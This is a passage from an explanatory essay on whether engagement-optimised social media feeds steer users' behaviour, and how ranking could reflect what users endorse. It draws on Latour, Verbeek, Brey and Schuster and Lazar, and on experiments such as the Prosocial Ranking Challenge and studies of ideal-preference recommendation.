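| Gripping novel | No | Sometimes | Very rarely | Small |
| Casino floor | Partly | Yes | For some gamblers | Serious for those gamblers |
| Autoplay | No | Yes | Can strengthen a habit | Greater if it is hard to turn off |
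| Persuasive friend | Not if he is open about his aims | Not if he cares about your reasons | No | Usually none |
| Feed the user has tuned | Less than usual | Partly | Can be | Can support autonomy |

Intent doesn't seem to explain why critics object to feeds when few people think thrillers wrong their readers. A thriller writer who ends each chapter on a cliffhanger intends to keep readers up past their bedtime, whereas the engineers behind a feed may have no such intention. It seems to matter more that a novel ends, is the same for every reader, and doesn't adjust itself to an individual's weaknesses.

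Casinos and novelists both try to hold people's attention, but some casino customers are addicted and lose money they need. Most feeds fall between the two. Like casinos, they have no natural end, but they are closer to novels in how little the user loses in a typical evening.

Viewers can see what autoplay does, so it is hard to call it manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition, which requires the influence to be hidden. It can still undermine a viewer's plan to stop, because the next episode plays unless the viewer decides to stop it. A friend who says "just one more episode" exerts similar pressure, but can relent on hearing that the viewer has an early meeting.

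Tuning a feed helps with some of these problems. If the woman on TikTok filters out football and asks for cooking, she has chosen the subject and knows more about why she sees those videos. But the system may still pick the cooking videos most likely to keep her watching after she meant to stop.

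## Technology designed to guide people morally, and how an engagement feed differs

Some technology is designed to steer people's behaviour. A council that wants drivers to slow down outside a school can put up a sign, post a police officer or build a speed bump. Drivers may ignore the sign, and the officer eventually goes off duty, but the bump works at all hours because driving over it fast risks damaging the car's suspension. Philosophers and sociologists have debated such devices since the early 1990s, mostly using doors, cars and showers as examples. An engagement feed also changes how people act, but the engineers who train it rarely aim for any particular behaviour beyond staying, clicking and coming back.

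### Scripts

One morning the French sociologist Bruno Latour got into his car in a bad mood and decided not to wear his seat belt. An alarm sounded, and after twenty seconds he gave in. In *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, Latour (1992) asks whether the morality was in him or in the car, and answers that it took the driver, the car, its engineers and the police together to make him behave.

Latour uses *delegation* to mean handing a task to a person or a thing. A council delegates a police officer's work to a speed bump, which the French call a policeman lying down. Delegation can have unwanted effects. For example, a hydraulic door closer shuts a door gently by storing some of the force from each visitor's push, and Latour noticed that his small nephews and his grandmother weren't strong enough to open it.

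The word *script* comes from Latour's colleague Madeleine Akrich. In *The De-Scription of Technical Objects*, she argues that designers imagine the skills, tastes and motives of a device's future users and build that picture into the device as a script. One Angolan hoe has two handles because its makers expected women to use it with children on their backs. Users may refuse to follow the script. Latour imagines having a mechanic disconnect the sensor in his seat belt, only for engineers to invent a belt that straps him in automatically.

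The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek phrases the speed bump's script as "slow down when you approach me". The wording is only a convenience, because the bump works through its physical effect on a car, unlike a road sign, which works through its meaning.

Verbeek (2006), in *Materializing Morality*, argues that designers answer an ethical question whether they mean to or not, because ethics asks how people should act and devices help to shape how people act. He calls this influence *technological mediation*, and it covers both what people do and what they perceive. For example, someone who buys a microwave oven to save time may end up regularly eating ready meals alone. An ultrasound scan can show the thickness of a fetus's neck, which indicates the risk of Down's syndrome, and so presents the unborn child to its parents as a possible patient.

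### Moralising devices instead of people

Verbeek's teacher Hans Achterhuis had already called for designers to use this influence deliberately. According to FutureLearn's *How can you design moral technology?*, he wrote his 1995 article in response to environmental campaigners who wanted people to think morally about every light bulb, shower and car journey. Achterhuis thought such constant reflection would make ordinary life impossible. He proposed *moralising technology* instead, which means designing devices to lead people to act well. For example, a showerhead can reduce water use, and a turnstile can ensure passengers have tickets.

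People can also do this to themselves by arranging their surroundings to fit principles they hold but often fail to follow. The phone users who chose daily time limits they couldn't extend were doing something close to what Achterhuis recommended.

Two later approaches are less tied to morality. *Persuasive Computers* (Fogg, 1998) defines a persuasive computer as an interactive technology that attempts to change attitudes or behaviour, which includes software that sells shoes. For Fogg, the intent to persuade can come from the people who make the technology, from someone who gives it to others (such as an employer who hands out step counters to staff), or from the users themselves (such as a runner who buys one). *Persuasive Systems*, an overview from the engineers' association IEEE, restricts the term to systems that don't coerce people and whose designers have a particular outcome in mind.

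The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the *nudge* in their 2008 book of that name. A nudge is a way of arranging choices that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or much altering their financial incentives. A canteen manager nudges customers by putting fruit at eye level, but not by taking cake off the menu. Thaler and Sunstein want nudges to make people better off by their own standards.

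### The car that wouldn't start

In the mid-1970s, American law briefly required cars that would not start until their occupants had fastened their seat belts. Sensors in the seats detected a person's weight, and an electrical link to the starter kept the car from starting if the belt was unfastened. Brey (2006), in *Ethical Aspects of Behavior Steering Technology*, uses this interlock to introduce *behaviour-steering technology*. One of the main functions of such technology is to make users behave as another party who controls it wants, whether or not the users want to.

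The interlock often failed, and people could defeat it by fastening the belt and stuffing it under the seat. A driver with a heavy parcel on the passenger seat had to buckle the parcel in. Many drivers had the interlock removed illegally, some went to court over their civil liberties, and lawmakers repealed the requirement.

Brey proposes three tests for devices like this, concerning freedom, democracy and responsibility. In the freedom test, he distinguishes interference with people's actions from loss of control over their lives. Interference can be justified if doing without the device would do more harm than the loss of liberty, even when most users dislike it, but it must not violate basic rights such as freedom of speech. People risk losing control over their lives only when machines start to set their larger goals. An air bag that inflates automatically doesn't create that risk, because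 few drivers want to decide when it inflates, but a car that decided where its driver wanted to go would.

A device passes the democratic test if it has gone through a process like lawmaking. People with different interests should have a say, and non-experts should be able to understand what the device will do, even if they don't understand the engineering. It passes the responsibility test if makers and users know in advance who will answer for any harm. For example, if a car takes over the brakes in a skid and someone dies, the driver can say she wasn't the one braking.

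### Freedom and technocracy

Achterhuis's Dutch critics thought he had given up on freedom. They said that people steered by devices aren't choosing to act well, and that conduct nobody chose isn't moral. They also accused him of favouring technocracy, in which engineers settle questions that belong to democratic politics.

In reply to the first complaint, Verbeek argues that the law against murder also limits freedom, yet hardly anyone feels degraded by it, so he sees no reason to object to a speed bump where children play. He adds that since devices influence people anyway, designers should give that influence a desirable form. They can do so without force. For example, Sigrid Smits designed a sofa with a velour covering whose stitched pattern appears only as the fabric wears, so that owners might grow attached to the sofa instead of throwing it away.

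Verbeek answers the charge of technocracy by arguing that if nobody discusses how a device will change behaviour, its designers decide alone, which is what the critics fear. He recommends constructive technology assessment, in which users, pressure groups, companies and designers meet while a product is being designed and try to agree on it. He also wants them to predict how the product will change what people do.

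The comparison with law is weaker than it looks, because a driver can break a law and take the consequences but can't override an alcohol lock. Schiaffonati (2024), in *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies*, imagines a lock that never misreads a driver's breath, keeps the data private and adds nothing to the price of the car. She reports that most people still say they wouldn't buy it. The lock would stop a driver even in the rare case where breaking the law is right, such as when a man has drunk three glasses of wine, his wife is having a heart attack and the nearest ambulance is an hour away. A speed bump is better in this respect, because a driver in an emergency can take it fast and pay for the damage.

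Verbeek's early replies also leave the point about moral worth unanswered. He addressed it more fully in a 2012 symposium on his work, which the philosopher Evan Selinger introduced in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*. In the symposium, Verbeek argues that people can be free while technology influences them, if they understand how it does so and take an active part in shaping its effect on their lives. Martin Peterson, another contributor, compared this redefinition of freedom to Orwell's Newspeak, and Verbeek answered that he was building on Isaiah Berlin and Michel Foucault. Whether or not it defines freedom, Verbeek's condition is demanding, though drivers can form a view of a speed bump because they can see it.

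This complicates his point that designers can seduce people instead of forcing them. In its course, FutureLearn sorts influences by how visible and how forceful they are. A speed limiter in a car is visible and strong, a signal reminding schoolchildren to wash their hands is visible and weak, and the ageing sofa is hidden and weak. FutureLearn considers influence that is both hidden and strong the most debatable. An example is a building without a lift, which makes people exercise on the stairs. Designers who replace force with hidden seduction may therefore leave people less able to form what Verbeek calls a free relation to technology.

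Verbeek's democratic remedy is incomplete too. He accepts that no meeting can foresee every effect, and an agreement among the people in a room is not a vote. Schiaffonati imagines a smart showerhead that learns a person's habits and cuts their water use by up to half without spoiling the shower. Almost everybody says they would buy one, whereas people dislike the alcohol lock. Yet the lock is more democratic, because it enforces a law that elected representatives passed, while a few people at a company would choose the showerhead's values out of public view.

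### A speed bump, a nudge and a feed

This section compares a speed bump outside a school, fruit at eye level in a canteen, and a video feed that ranks mainly by predicted watch time.

| | Speed bump | Fruit at eye level | Engagement feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the end? | The council | The canteen manager | The company, which chose engagement |
| Whose good does it serve? | Mainly pedestrians' | The customers', if the manager is right about them | The company's, and users' where the two coincide |
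| Can the user see it? | Yes | The fruit, but perhaps not the reason for its position | The videos, but not why they are in that order |
| Does it adapt to the individual? | No | No | Yes, after every few swipes |
| Can people contest it? | Yes, through the council | They can take the cake or complain | They can adjust some settings or leave |
| Did anyone intend the conduct? | Yes | Yes | Watching and returning, yes; most of the rest, no |

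It can be acceptable for a technology to serve people other than its user. A speed bump slows drivers to protect other people's children, and few drivers could object to that on reflection. A feed that kept people watching for the company's benefit would need a different defence, such as that users also benefit or have agreed to the exchange.

The feed is hard to place on FutureLearn's scale of force because its influence builds up over time. Any single recommendation is weak, since the woman on TikTok can swipe past it in a second. But after two hours, the feed may have changed her evening more than a speed bump changes a driver's journey.

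The feed differs most from older devices in that it adapts to each user. Schuster and Lazar (2024), in *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, observe that few offline influences combine a close friend's knowledge of a person's weaknesses with a billboard's reach. A recommender system can combine them. Adaptation also makes the feed harder to contest. Everyone who drives down a street meets the same speed bump, so residents can compare their experiences, measure the traffic and bring figures to a council meeting. Two neighbours on TikTok see different videos, and neither can easily tell whether a bad evening came from the ranking or from her own mood.

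Visibility can help people oppose a technology. Drivers knew that the interlock was stopping their cars and whose law required it, and they got rid of it. X's users can read the weights in its formula, but doing so doesn't give them a vote on those weights.

### Does a feed have a script?

If a script is what designers build into a device, much of a feed's effect on people seems to be unscripted. For example, nobody at TikTok wrote an instruction to keep a particular woman awake watching cooking videos.

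Part of Akrich's account applies to engagement feeds. She argues that designers build a picture of the user into a technology, and an engagement feed assumes a user whose clicks and watch time show what they want. This assumption of revealed preference is part of what Akrich calls the script. She tells designers and sociologists to look for the gap between this projected user and the real one. The TikTok user's plan to stop after twenty minutes is an example of that gap.

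One of Akrich's cases shows how badly a device can serve its users even when no one intends it to. A French government agency paid for solar lighting kits for poorer countries. The engineers wanted a kit that nobody could break, so they used non-standard plugs, fixed lengths of wire and sealed batteries, and left out a separate switch because people might use it to tamper with the circuit. The contractor banned local electricians, who knew alternating current but not direct current. As a result, people in African villages couldn't fit the kit to their rooms, buy spare parts outside the capital or easily reach the switch on the lamp. Every decision had made sense to the engineers, whose clients were the agency and the governments that received the gift. Most feeds have a similar arrangement, since advertisers pay for a service that other people use.

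Verbeek argues that mediation comes from the designer, from the way people use a device, and from the technology itself, which can produce *emergent* forms that nobody planned. Architects designed revolving doors to keep out draughts, but the doors also kept out people in wheelchairs. Ultrasound is his main example in the symposium. Its developers did not set out to change decisions about abortion, but expectant parents now face a choice that earlier parents didn't have.

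The videos that keep a viewer up are emergent in this sense, but unlike the revolving door's exclusion of wheelchairs, they serve the design's objective. Shutting out wheelchairs did nothing to keep draughts out, so the architects gained nothing from it. If a certain kind of video keeps tired people watching, a system trained on watch time will learn to show them more of it, and the effect persists because it serves that objective. A viewer's tiredness the next morning is more like the problem with the door, since it does nothing for watch time and the system may never record it. Verbeek's category of emergence covers both effects, although engineers can predict the choice of videos in outline. They know that the system will end up showing something that keeps people watching, even if they can't say what.

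It may be clearer to say that the company has delegated the writing of scripts to software. A council that installs a concrete speed bump has decided that cars should slow down and uses the bump to slow them, whereas a company that trains a feed on watch time decides only that people should keep watching and uses software to find what will keep each person watching.

Peterson would object that scripting or mediating what people do isn't enough to make a technology morally interesting. The Matterhorn also shapes what climbers do and experience, he points out, and no one thinks a mountain is morally interesting for that reason. Verbeek replies that he doesn't regard things as moral agents on their own, and that Peterson is wrong to look only for human intentions behind them. The objection is simpler to answer for a feed because, unlike the Matterhorn, a feed changes according to what keeps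 people on it longest.

The sociologist Trevor Pinch, who has studied traffic calming and invisible dog fences, wants intention and meaning back at the centre of the study of such technology. A researcher following his approach would ask the people who approve ranking changes what they thought they were doing. This seems partly right, since somebody chose to reward watch time, but it would miss what the system learned afterwards.

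Brey's definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require anyone to have planned each effect. The test is whether one of the technology's main functions is to make users behave as another party in control of it wants. When engineers keep or drop a feature according to what it makes people do, producing that behaviour is one of its functions. Many engineers choose ranking changes this way, and Meta and Pinterest both reported ranking changes as successes because people used the apps more. A platform could reply that its feed's function is to find good videos and that long sessions are a by-product, as repeat custom is for a good restaurant. That reply would be convincing if engineers chose ranking changes by the quality of the videos rather than by users' behaviour.

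A feed that ranks mainly by engagement therefore counts as behaviour-steering technology because someone in control of it wants people to watch, click and return. Other effects, such as anger, lost sleep or a new interest in wristwatches, count only if someone in control wants them too. The feed isn't moralised technology in Achterhuis's sense, because no one designed it to lead people to act well.

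An engagement feed does fairly well on the interference part of Brey's freedom test, because it blocks almost nothing. It does worse on control over one's life if it shapes what people plan and care about, as X's feed apparently did when it changed which policies some users wanted the government to pursue. It fails the democratic test, because the company sets the objective without anything like a legislative process. Responsibility is harder to judge, because Brey assumes that someone wanted the conduct in question.

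### Attention as a moral skill

Schuster and Lazar make a different complaint, which would apply even to a feed that always showed people the right things. They hold that paying attention well is a moral skill, and they judge attention by its object, its amount, its manner and the reason for it. Suppose a swimmer sees a small child struggling in shallow water. If he is so preoccupied with his lap time that he responds slowly, he has noticed the right thing but given it too little attention. If he has to force himself to concentrate on her, he is attending to her in the wrong way. If he watches her only because he is her babysitter and fears a lawsuit, his reason is poor, although he still does the right thing by saving her.

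People learn this skill the way bicycle mechanics learn theirs, through practice, feedback and the tools they have. For example, a child may stare at someone in a wheelchair until she learns from adults, and from the person's reaction, not to.

Feeds that optimise for engagement can misdirect attention because the most engaging post is often not the most important one. Schuster and Lazar call it a coincidence when a worthy cause goes viral, as awareness of the disease ALS did in 2014. But suppose a feed reliably showed you the posts of a friend who had become depressed after her divorce. If you thought of her only when her posts appeared, you would still be failing as a friend, because your reason for attending to her would have little to do with her.

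Schuster and Lazar's argument about *deskilling*, or losing a skill by handing it to a machine, starts from research on automation. When a car drives itself well enough, people stop watching the road closely and get worse at stepping in. Schuster and Lazar see no reason why attention should be different, and suspect that people who leave it to a feed for hours a day will notice less for themselves, online and off. They add that morally charged posts attract more engagement than neutral ones, so a feed may also get people used to reacting strongly to whatever provokes them.

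They admit that the evidence is indirect and correlational, partly, they say, because platforms don't let outside researchers run experiments. One study they draw on found that people who often use several media at once are more easily distracted, but distractible people may be more inclined to use media that way. The comparison with cars is also imperfect, because someone who swipes past two hundred videos in an evening is constantly making choices, unlike a driver who has stopped looking at the road. Still, she is mostly practising spotting what appeals to her. A direct test would compare how well people notice a friend's trouble after some months with and without a ranked feed.

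The argument also counts against moralised devices. Schiaffonati worries that people who delegate moral decisions to machines will lose the ability to make them, and a driver who slows down only for speed bumps may never learn to look out for children. Achterhuis would presumably answer that people delegate such decisions because nobody can deliberate about everything, and that someone who doesn't have to think about how much water her shower uses has more attention left for her friends.

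The same defence would apply to a feed that saved people attention. Schuster and Lazar accept that a feed might do this, because no one could sort through the internet unaided. But they also cite estimates that the average internet user spends about two and a half hours a day on social media, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that feeds save attention.

### Streaks, reminders and prayers

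Many products mix moral guidance with engagement, and they show which of the differences matter.

Fitness apps often count a *streak*, the number of days in a row on which someone has exercised. A woman who installs one because she wants to run more intends it to persuade her. She can see how it influences her, she chose its goal, and the goal is good for her. On day 200 she has a sore knee and runs anyway to keep her streak, which now works against her reason for installing the app. Whether the app still serves her depends on how its makers handle such days. If they let her rest without losing the streak, even though fewer people then open the app, they are treating her fitness as the goal. If they would remove that option as soon as daily use fell, they are putting use of the app ahead of her fitness.

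Celebrity sleep reminders on a Chinese video platform increased late-night use, even though asking people to stop seems well-intentioned. Whatever the platform intended, the reminders were part of a system that learned from how people responded to them. This is an extreme example of Verbeek's point that designers can't simply build a desired behaviour into a product. The time limits that phone users set for themselves worked better. Those users had chosen the goal, and the tool did more than remind them of it.

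Moral content doesn't make an app moralised technology if the software selects that content for retention. For example, a devotional app might offer a short reflection every morning and rank its reflections by how many users come back the next day. The users want to pray regularly and the company profits when they do, but their interests can still conflict. One reflection on forgiveness might lead a man to spend the week making peace with his brother and forget to open the app. Another might leave him vaguely guilty and promise the answer tomorrow. The ranking will favour the second because it brings him back the next day.

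However, returning every day is part of keeping up a practice of prayer, which is not true of watching short videos. Retention is therefore a better proxy for users' long-term interests on the prayer app than on TikTok, and the app might do more good than harm. Its users would be safer if the company also asked them occasionally whether the reflections were helping, and was willing to lose some of them to praying without a phone.

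### Is it better when someone means to guide?

Intended guidance can seem better because somebody has at least thought about what is good for people. Critics can also dispute its aim. The lawmakers behind the interlock wanted people to wear seat belts, so anyone could ask whether the device achieved this and whether it was worth the trouble. When a feed makes people angrier, that isn't its official aim, so the company needn't defend the effect, and its engineers may have little reason to look for it if engagement is high.

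But people can also build bad aims into technology. Schiaffonati retells Langdon Winner's account of Robert Moses, who planned many of New York's roads and parks in the first half of the twentieth century. In Winner's account, Moses had the bridges over the roads to Jones Beach built too low for buses, to keep out the poor and black people who travelled on them. The sociologist Bernward Joerges later disputed this story, partly because the authorities banned commercial vehicles from such parkways anyway. Even if the story is false, it shows how a structure could keep excluding people for decades after its designer has gone. Brey imagines a worse case, in which a car uses a camera to check the driver and starts only for men. Its designers might sincerely believe that they were guiding people morally.

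The best argument for a feed without a moral aim is that a platform with a billion users serves people who disagree deeply about how to live. If it maximises watch time, it will show sermons to a believer and lectures on atheism to an atheist, and won't try to convert either. Many people would prefer that to a feed that promoted the company owner's idea of virtue, especially if the owner could tailor it to each user's weaknesses.

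Indifference can therefore be safer than a bad aim, but it isn't necessarily neutral. Twitter's ranking wasn't designed to promote any doctrine, yet it selected political tweets that were angrier than those in the chronological feed and that users wanted less. An atheist and a believer could both end up seeing the most infuriating representatives of the other side.

The argument also doesn't count equally against all intended guidance. If Winner was right about the bridges, the most alarming thing about them is that a family on a bus could not have known that anyone had planned to exclude them. A council that builds a speed bump also has an aim, and may be wrong about it, but residents know what the bump is for and can vote the council out. A platform that openly slowed its feed after midnight, and let users switch this off, would be acting more like the council. Promoting wholesome videos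 without telling users would be closer to what Moses is said to have done, even if the platform was right that the videos were wholesome.

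## Ranking for what users would endorse

A platform can keep its ranking formula and change what goes into it. The formula adds up weighted predictions, which don't have to be predictions of clicks. Engineers can add a prediction of what a user would say about a post if asked, or apply an instruction she has typed. They can favour posts that people on opposite sides both approve of. They can also add breaks to the feed, and judge all these changes over months instead of days.

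### Predicting survey answers

Much like YouTube with its ratings, other platforms ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe already used such surveys. Random sampling helps because it also reaches users outside the small group who produce most of the clicks.

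Take the earlier example of a friend's new kitchen and a complaint about cyclists. With a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply, the kitchen scored 0.20 and the complaint 0.34. Suppose the model now predicts a 70% chance that the user would call the kitchen worth her time, and a 30% chance for the complaint. If the company gives that prediction a weight of 0.5, the scores become:

- Kitchen: 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.55
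- Complaint: 0.34 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.49

The kitchen moves to the top, as it would with any survey weight above 0.35. For every hundred such swaps, the platform can expect two fewer replies and six more likes.

Real predictions are much less certain. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, and a model that weak will keep most of its estimates near the average. If it predicted 55% for the kitchen and 45% for the complaint, the complaint would still rank first, with a score of 0.565 to 0.475. The company would need a weight above 1.4 to reverse the order, which would also magnify the model's errors.

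Using survey answers in ranking doesn't always reduce engagement. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on user surveys increased engagement, retention and satisfaction on Facebook's short videos. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), researchers added questionnaire answers to the ranking on another short-video platform, and both watch time and reported satisfaction rose. They interpret this as sustained value for users, but their test lasted seven days.

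The wording of a survey question affects what its answers measure. Facebook asked "How well does this video match your interests?", according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026). The woman who stayed up until eleven watching cooking videos could truthfully give every video the top rating. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" comes closer to measuring what she endorses, but Cunningham and colleagues report that this is a low bar and that people rarely answer below 4 out of 5. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly favourable options, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

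A survey can also become another proxy for engagement if a company keeps only the questions that correlate with retention. Several platforms at the workshop had found at least one survey model that correlated with long-term retention, while other questions showed no such link.

### Ideal and actual preferences

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) asked about endorsement more directly in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. In their first study, 898 people rated 52 posts of news articles on how much they actually wanted to read each one and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers trained models to predict both ratings from how inclined people were to read other articles now or save them for later.

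In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and the software then recommended one of ten further articles. It picked the article by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or take a random article from the ten. Whatever they chose, everybody then read the recommended article, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had accepted it. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models would have picked different articles, with ratings on a seven-point scale.

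| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommendation | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Likely to use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

In Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, the ideal-preference system got nearly a quarter fewer clicks, but people said they would pay 19% more for it. They were also more willing to use it again, which hints that the loss of clicks might shrink over time, but the difference in willingness was small and the experiment ended after one article.

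The ideal-preference system was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, and the other system a celebrity paternity scandal. People enjoyed the ideal-preference articles less but felt better off for reading them, so someone who values only enjoyment could reasonably prefer the other system. The ratings may also reflect what people felt they ought to say, and nobody checked whether readers of the finance tips later saved any money. Most people in the ideal-preference group preferred a random article to the one selected to match what they wanted on reflection. This would be a serious problem for a real app, because users could close it.

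A fairer test would let people use such a feed for a while. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a test like this, in which academics and Meta employees spend several months adjusting Facebook volunteers' feeds in response to the volunteers' feedback.

### Telling the feed what you want

Users can also say what they want. In February 2026 Meta added a feature called Dear Algo to Threads, its rival to X. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what she wants more or less of, and Threads adjusts her feed for three days. Other people can repost her request to apply it to their own feeds.

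In June, Instagram began letting people adjust the topics in its main feed (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook followed in October with a chatbot that accepts requests in ordinary language, and it may ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Not interested" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The companies still decide what people can ask for. For example, Instagram's tool doesn't let users request more posts from the accounts they follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*).

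Meta doesn't explain in its Threads announcement how a request becomes a ranking, but researchers have published their own designs. *Bonsai* (2025) builds feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders supply the ranking. A language model turns the user's request into a draft plan, which she can correct. The software then collects posts from the sources in the plan, scores each one against her stated preferences, and orders them by relevance, recency and popularity in the balance she has chosen. *PILOT* (2025) applies a user's written rules, starting with what to exclude, and attaches an explanation to each post. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviews the user and keeps asking until her answers are specific. The model is also instructed not to extrapolate when it summarises what she wants.

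The usual weakness of controls is that few people use them. At most platforms in the workshop, under a tenth of users used any control apart from following accounts, although one platform had shown that better prompting could increase participation up to tenfold. Participants thought that language models might help, but doubted that people who wouldn't press a button would write whole sentences. Meta's announcement gives no figures for how many people use Dear Algo or how it affects time spent. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026) describes such tools as a way for companies to boost engagement, so companies may lose nothing by offering them.

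Users haven't necessarily thought carefully about the requests they type. Meta suggests using Dear Algo during a live basketball game, which is sensible but closer to changing channels than to deciding how to spend one's evenings. Asking for more baseball and less stressful news also doesn't help someone stop scrolling at ten o'clock.

Even rarely used controls can improve a feed for people who never use them. Facebook found in 2022 that users gave negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Its engineers trained a model to predict dislikes and added it to the ranking. "Worth your time" answers rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory posts became 8 to 10% less common. But people have a reason to manipulate a signal that affects other people's feeds. A 2019 study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found Twitter users reporting and dismissing posts to help themselves or a cause.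 Some platforms now cap the influence of these signals or give less weight to users they don't trust.

### Approval from both sides

*Bridging* means favouring content that appeals to groups who usually disagree. Suppose 80% of Democrats and no Republicans would like one post, while 35% of each group would like another. If the groups are the same size, more people overall would like the first post, by 40% to 35%. A system that scores each post by the share of likes in its less enthusiastic group would rank the second post higher, by 35% to 0%.

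Twitter used a more elaborate version of this idea to choose which user-written corrective notes to display under tweets. Its researchers found that readers considered the chosen notes more helpful and that the notes corrected more false beliefs. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with politically mixed support were more respectful and contained less bullying.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and related methods during and after the 2024 American election. A browser extension changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. About 30% of them kept the ordinary ranking, and the rest got one of five alternatives:

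- more posts with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning;
- the same, with insults and moral outrage moved down;
- political posts that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans;
- political posts that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value;
- added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a group of 100 past about one person. The gap between how warmly people rated their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. With ten main outcomes, one result of this strength could be due to chance, but all five rankings reduced hostility. The ranking that added news and the one that moved insults down each had a significant effect on their own, but the ranking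 most like the 35% example did not.

The effect on engagement was small and varied by platform. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. The extension worked only on computers, and most people use social media on their phones, so a platform-wide change could have larger effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume its present ranking is the best for business. They also think six months was long enough for people's habits to settle, since users usually adapt to a new ranking in about three months.

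Participants also reported slightly worse experiences than people on the ordinary ranking, by 0.038 standard deviations, on questions about meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting or harmful content. The added news and the stereotype-breaking posts accounted for most of this difference. Well-being didn't measurably change, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who received extra news.

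Bridging scores are also proxies. The researchers had planned to include a score for nuance, but dropped it when they found that it mostly measured comment length. If a platform had used it, people who wanted attention would have had a reason to pad their comments.

### Breaks

Many platforms let users schedule reminders to take a break. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask when a platform that cares only about long-term engagement would suggest breaks itself. Their model borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. A user's rate of requests for new items, λ, grows while her interest, z, is high, but consuming items uses up interest, as foxes use up rabbits. If the app answers a share p of her requests with a suggestion to take a break, then:

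dλ/dt = −αλ + βzλ(1 − p)

dz/dt = γz(1 − z) − δzλ(1 − p)

Here α is how fast her habit fades by itself, β how strongly good items reinforce it, γ how fast interest recovers and δ how fast items use it up. In the long run both quantities settle down, and setting the two equations to zero gives:

z = α / (β(1 − p))

λ = γ(1 − z) / (δ(1 − p))

Suppose β is four times α, and γ/δ is 16 requests a day. Without breaks, interest settles at 0.25 and the user makes 12 requests a day. If the app answers half of her requests with a break, interest settles at 0.5 and she makes 16 requests a day, of which 8 bring her a video. She makes a third more requests but watches a third less. This would look like an improvement to a company that counts requests, but might not to one that sells an advertisement with every video. Breaks increase requests only when β is more than twice α. If the content is less compelling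 than that, they reduce requests as well as viewing.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users built from two real datasets, where it did much better than rules based only on immediate engagement. That is far weaker evidence than a field trial, and the sleep reminders in China show how differently real users and a real recommender can behave. The method also still optimises for engagement, so it suggests a break when the user is predicted to come back keener, which may not be when she needs to sleep.

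### Testing for months instead of weeks

A *holdout test* keeps some users on an old version of the feed, or on one without certain features, for a long time. It can give the opposite result to a launch test. Facebook removed some of its quality rules, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. The quality rules had therefore reduced use at first and increased it later. YouTube's viewing similarly recovered after it ranked sensational videos lower.

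Some losses in engagement grow over time instead of fading. When Facebook tried a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. The loss was much larger in the 2020 election experiment, which ran for three months. A short test can therefore overstate or understate the long-term loss.

Holdouts are much less useful for finding out whether a feed makes people's lives better. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. A company needs about 6,300 survey answers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, and about 157,000 for an effect of 0.01. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people after its "meaningful social interactions" change and found no difference in well-being between users who had the change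 and a group that had gone without it for six months. One platform at the workshop recommended asking people about their last session, which is easier to influence than life satisfaction and more informative than a rating of one post.

These tests, run on a small group of users, also don't show how creators would respond to a new ranking, because creators write for the feed that most users have. If everyone had the new ranking, creators might eventually write fewer insults or disguise them better.

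### Whose values?

These designs revive the objection that a platform shouldn't act as a moral guide, though the objection is weaker when the standard comes from the user. Khambatta and colleagues contrast their system with ordinary nudges, which need somebody to decide what is best for everyone. Theirs tries to learn what each person would ideally read, so it could recommend theology to one reader and motorcycles to another. But the standard doesn't come entirely from the user. Their models learned from other people's ratings, so an unusual reader will get what people who behave like her call ideal. The platform also writes the questions, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers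 matched its existing measures of misinformation.

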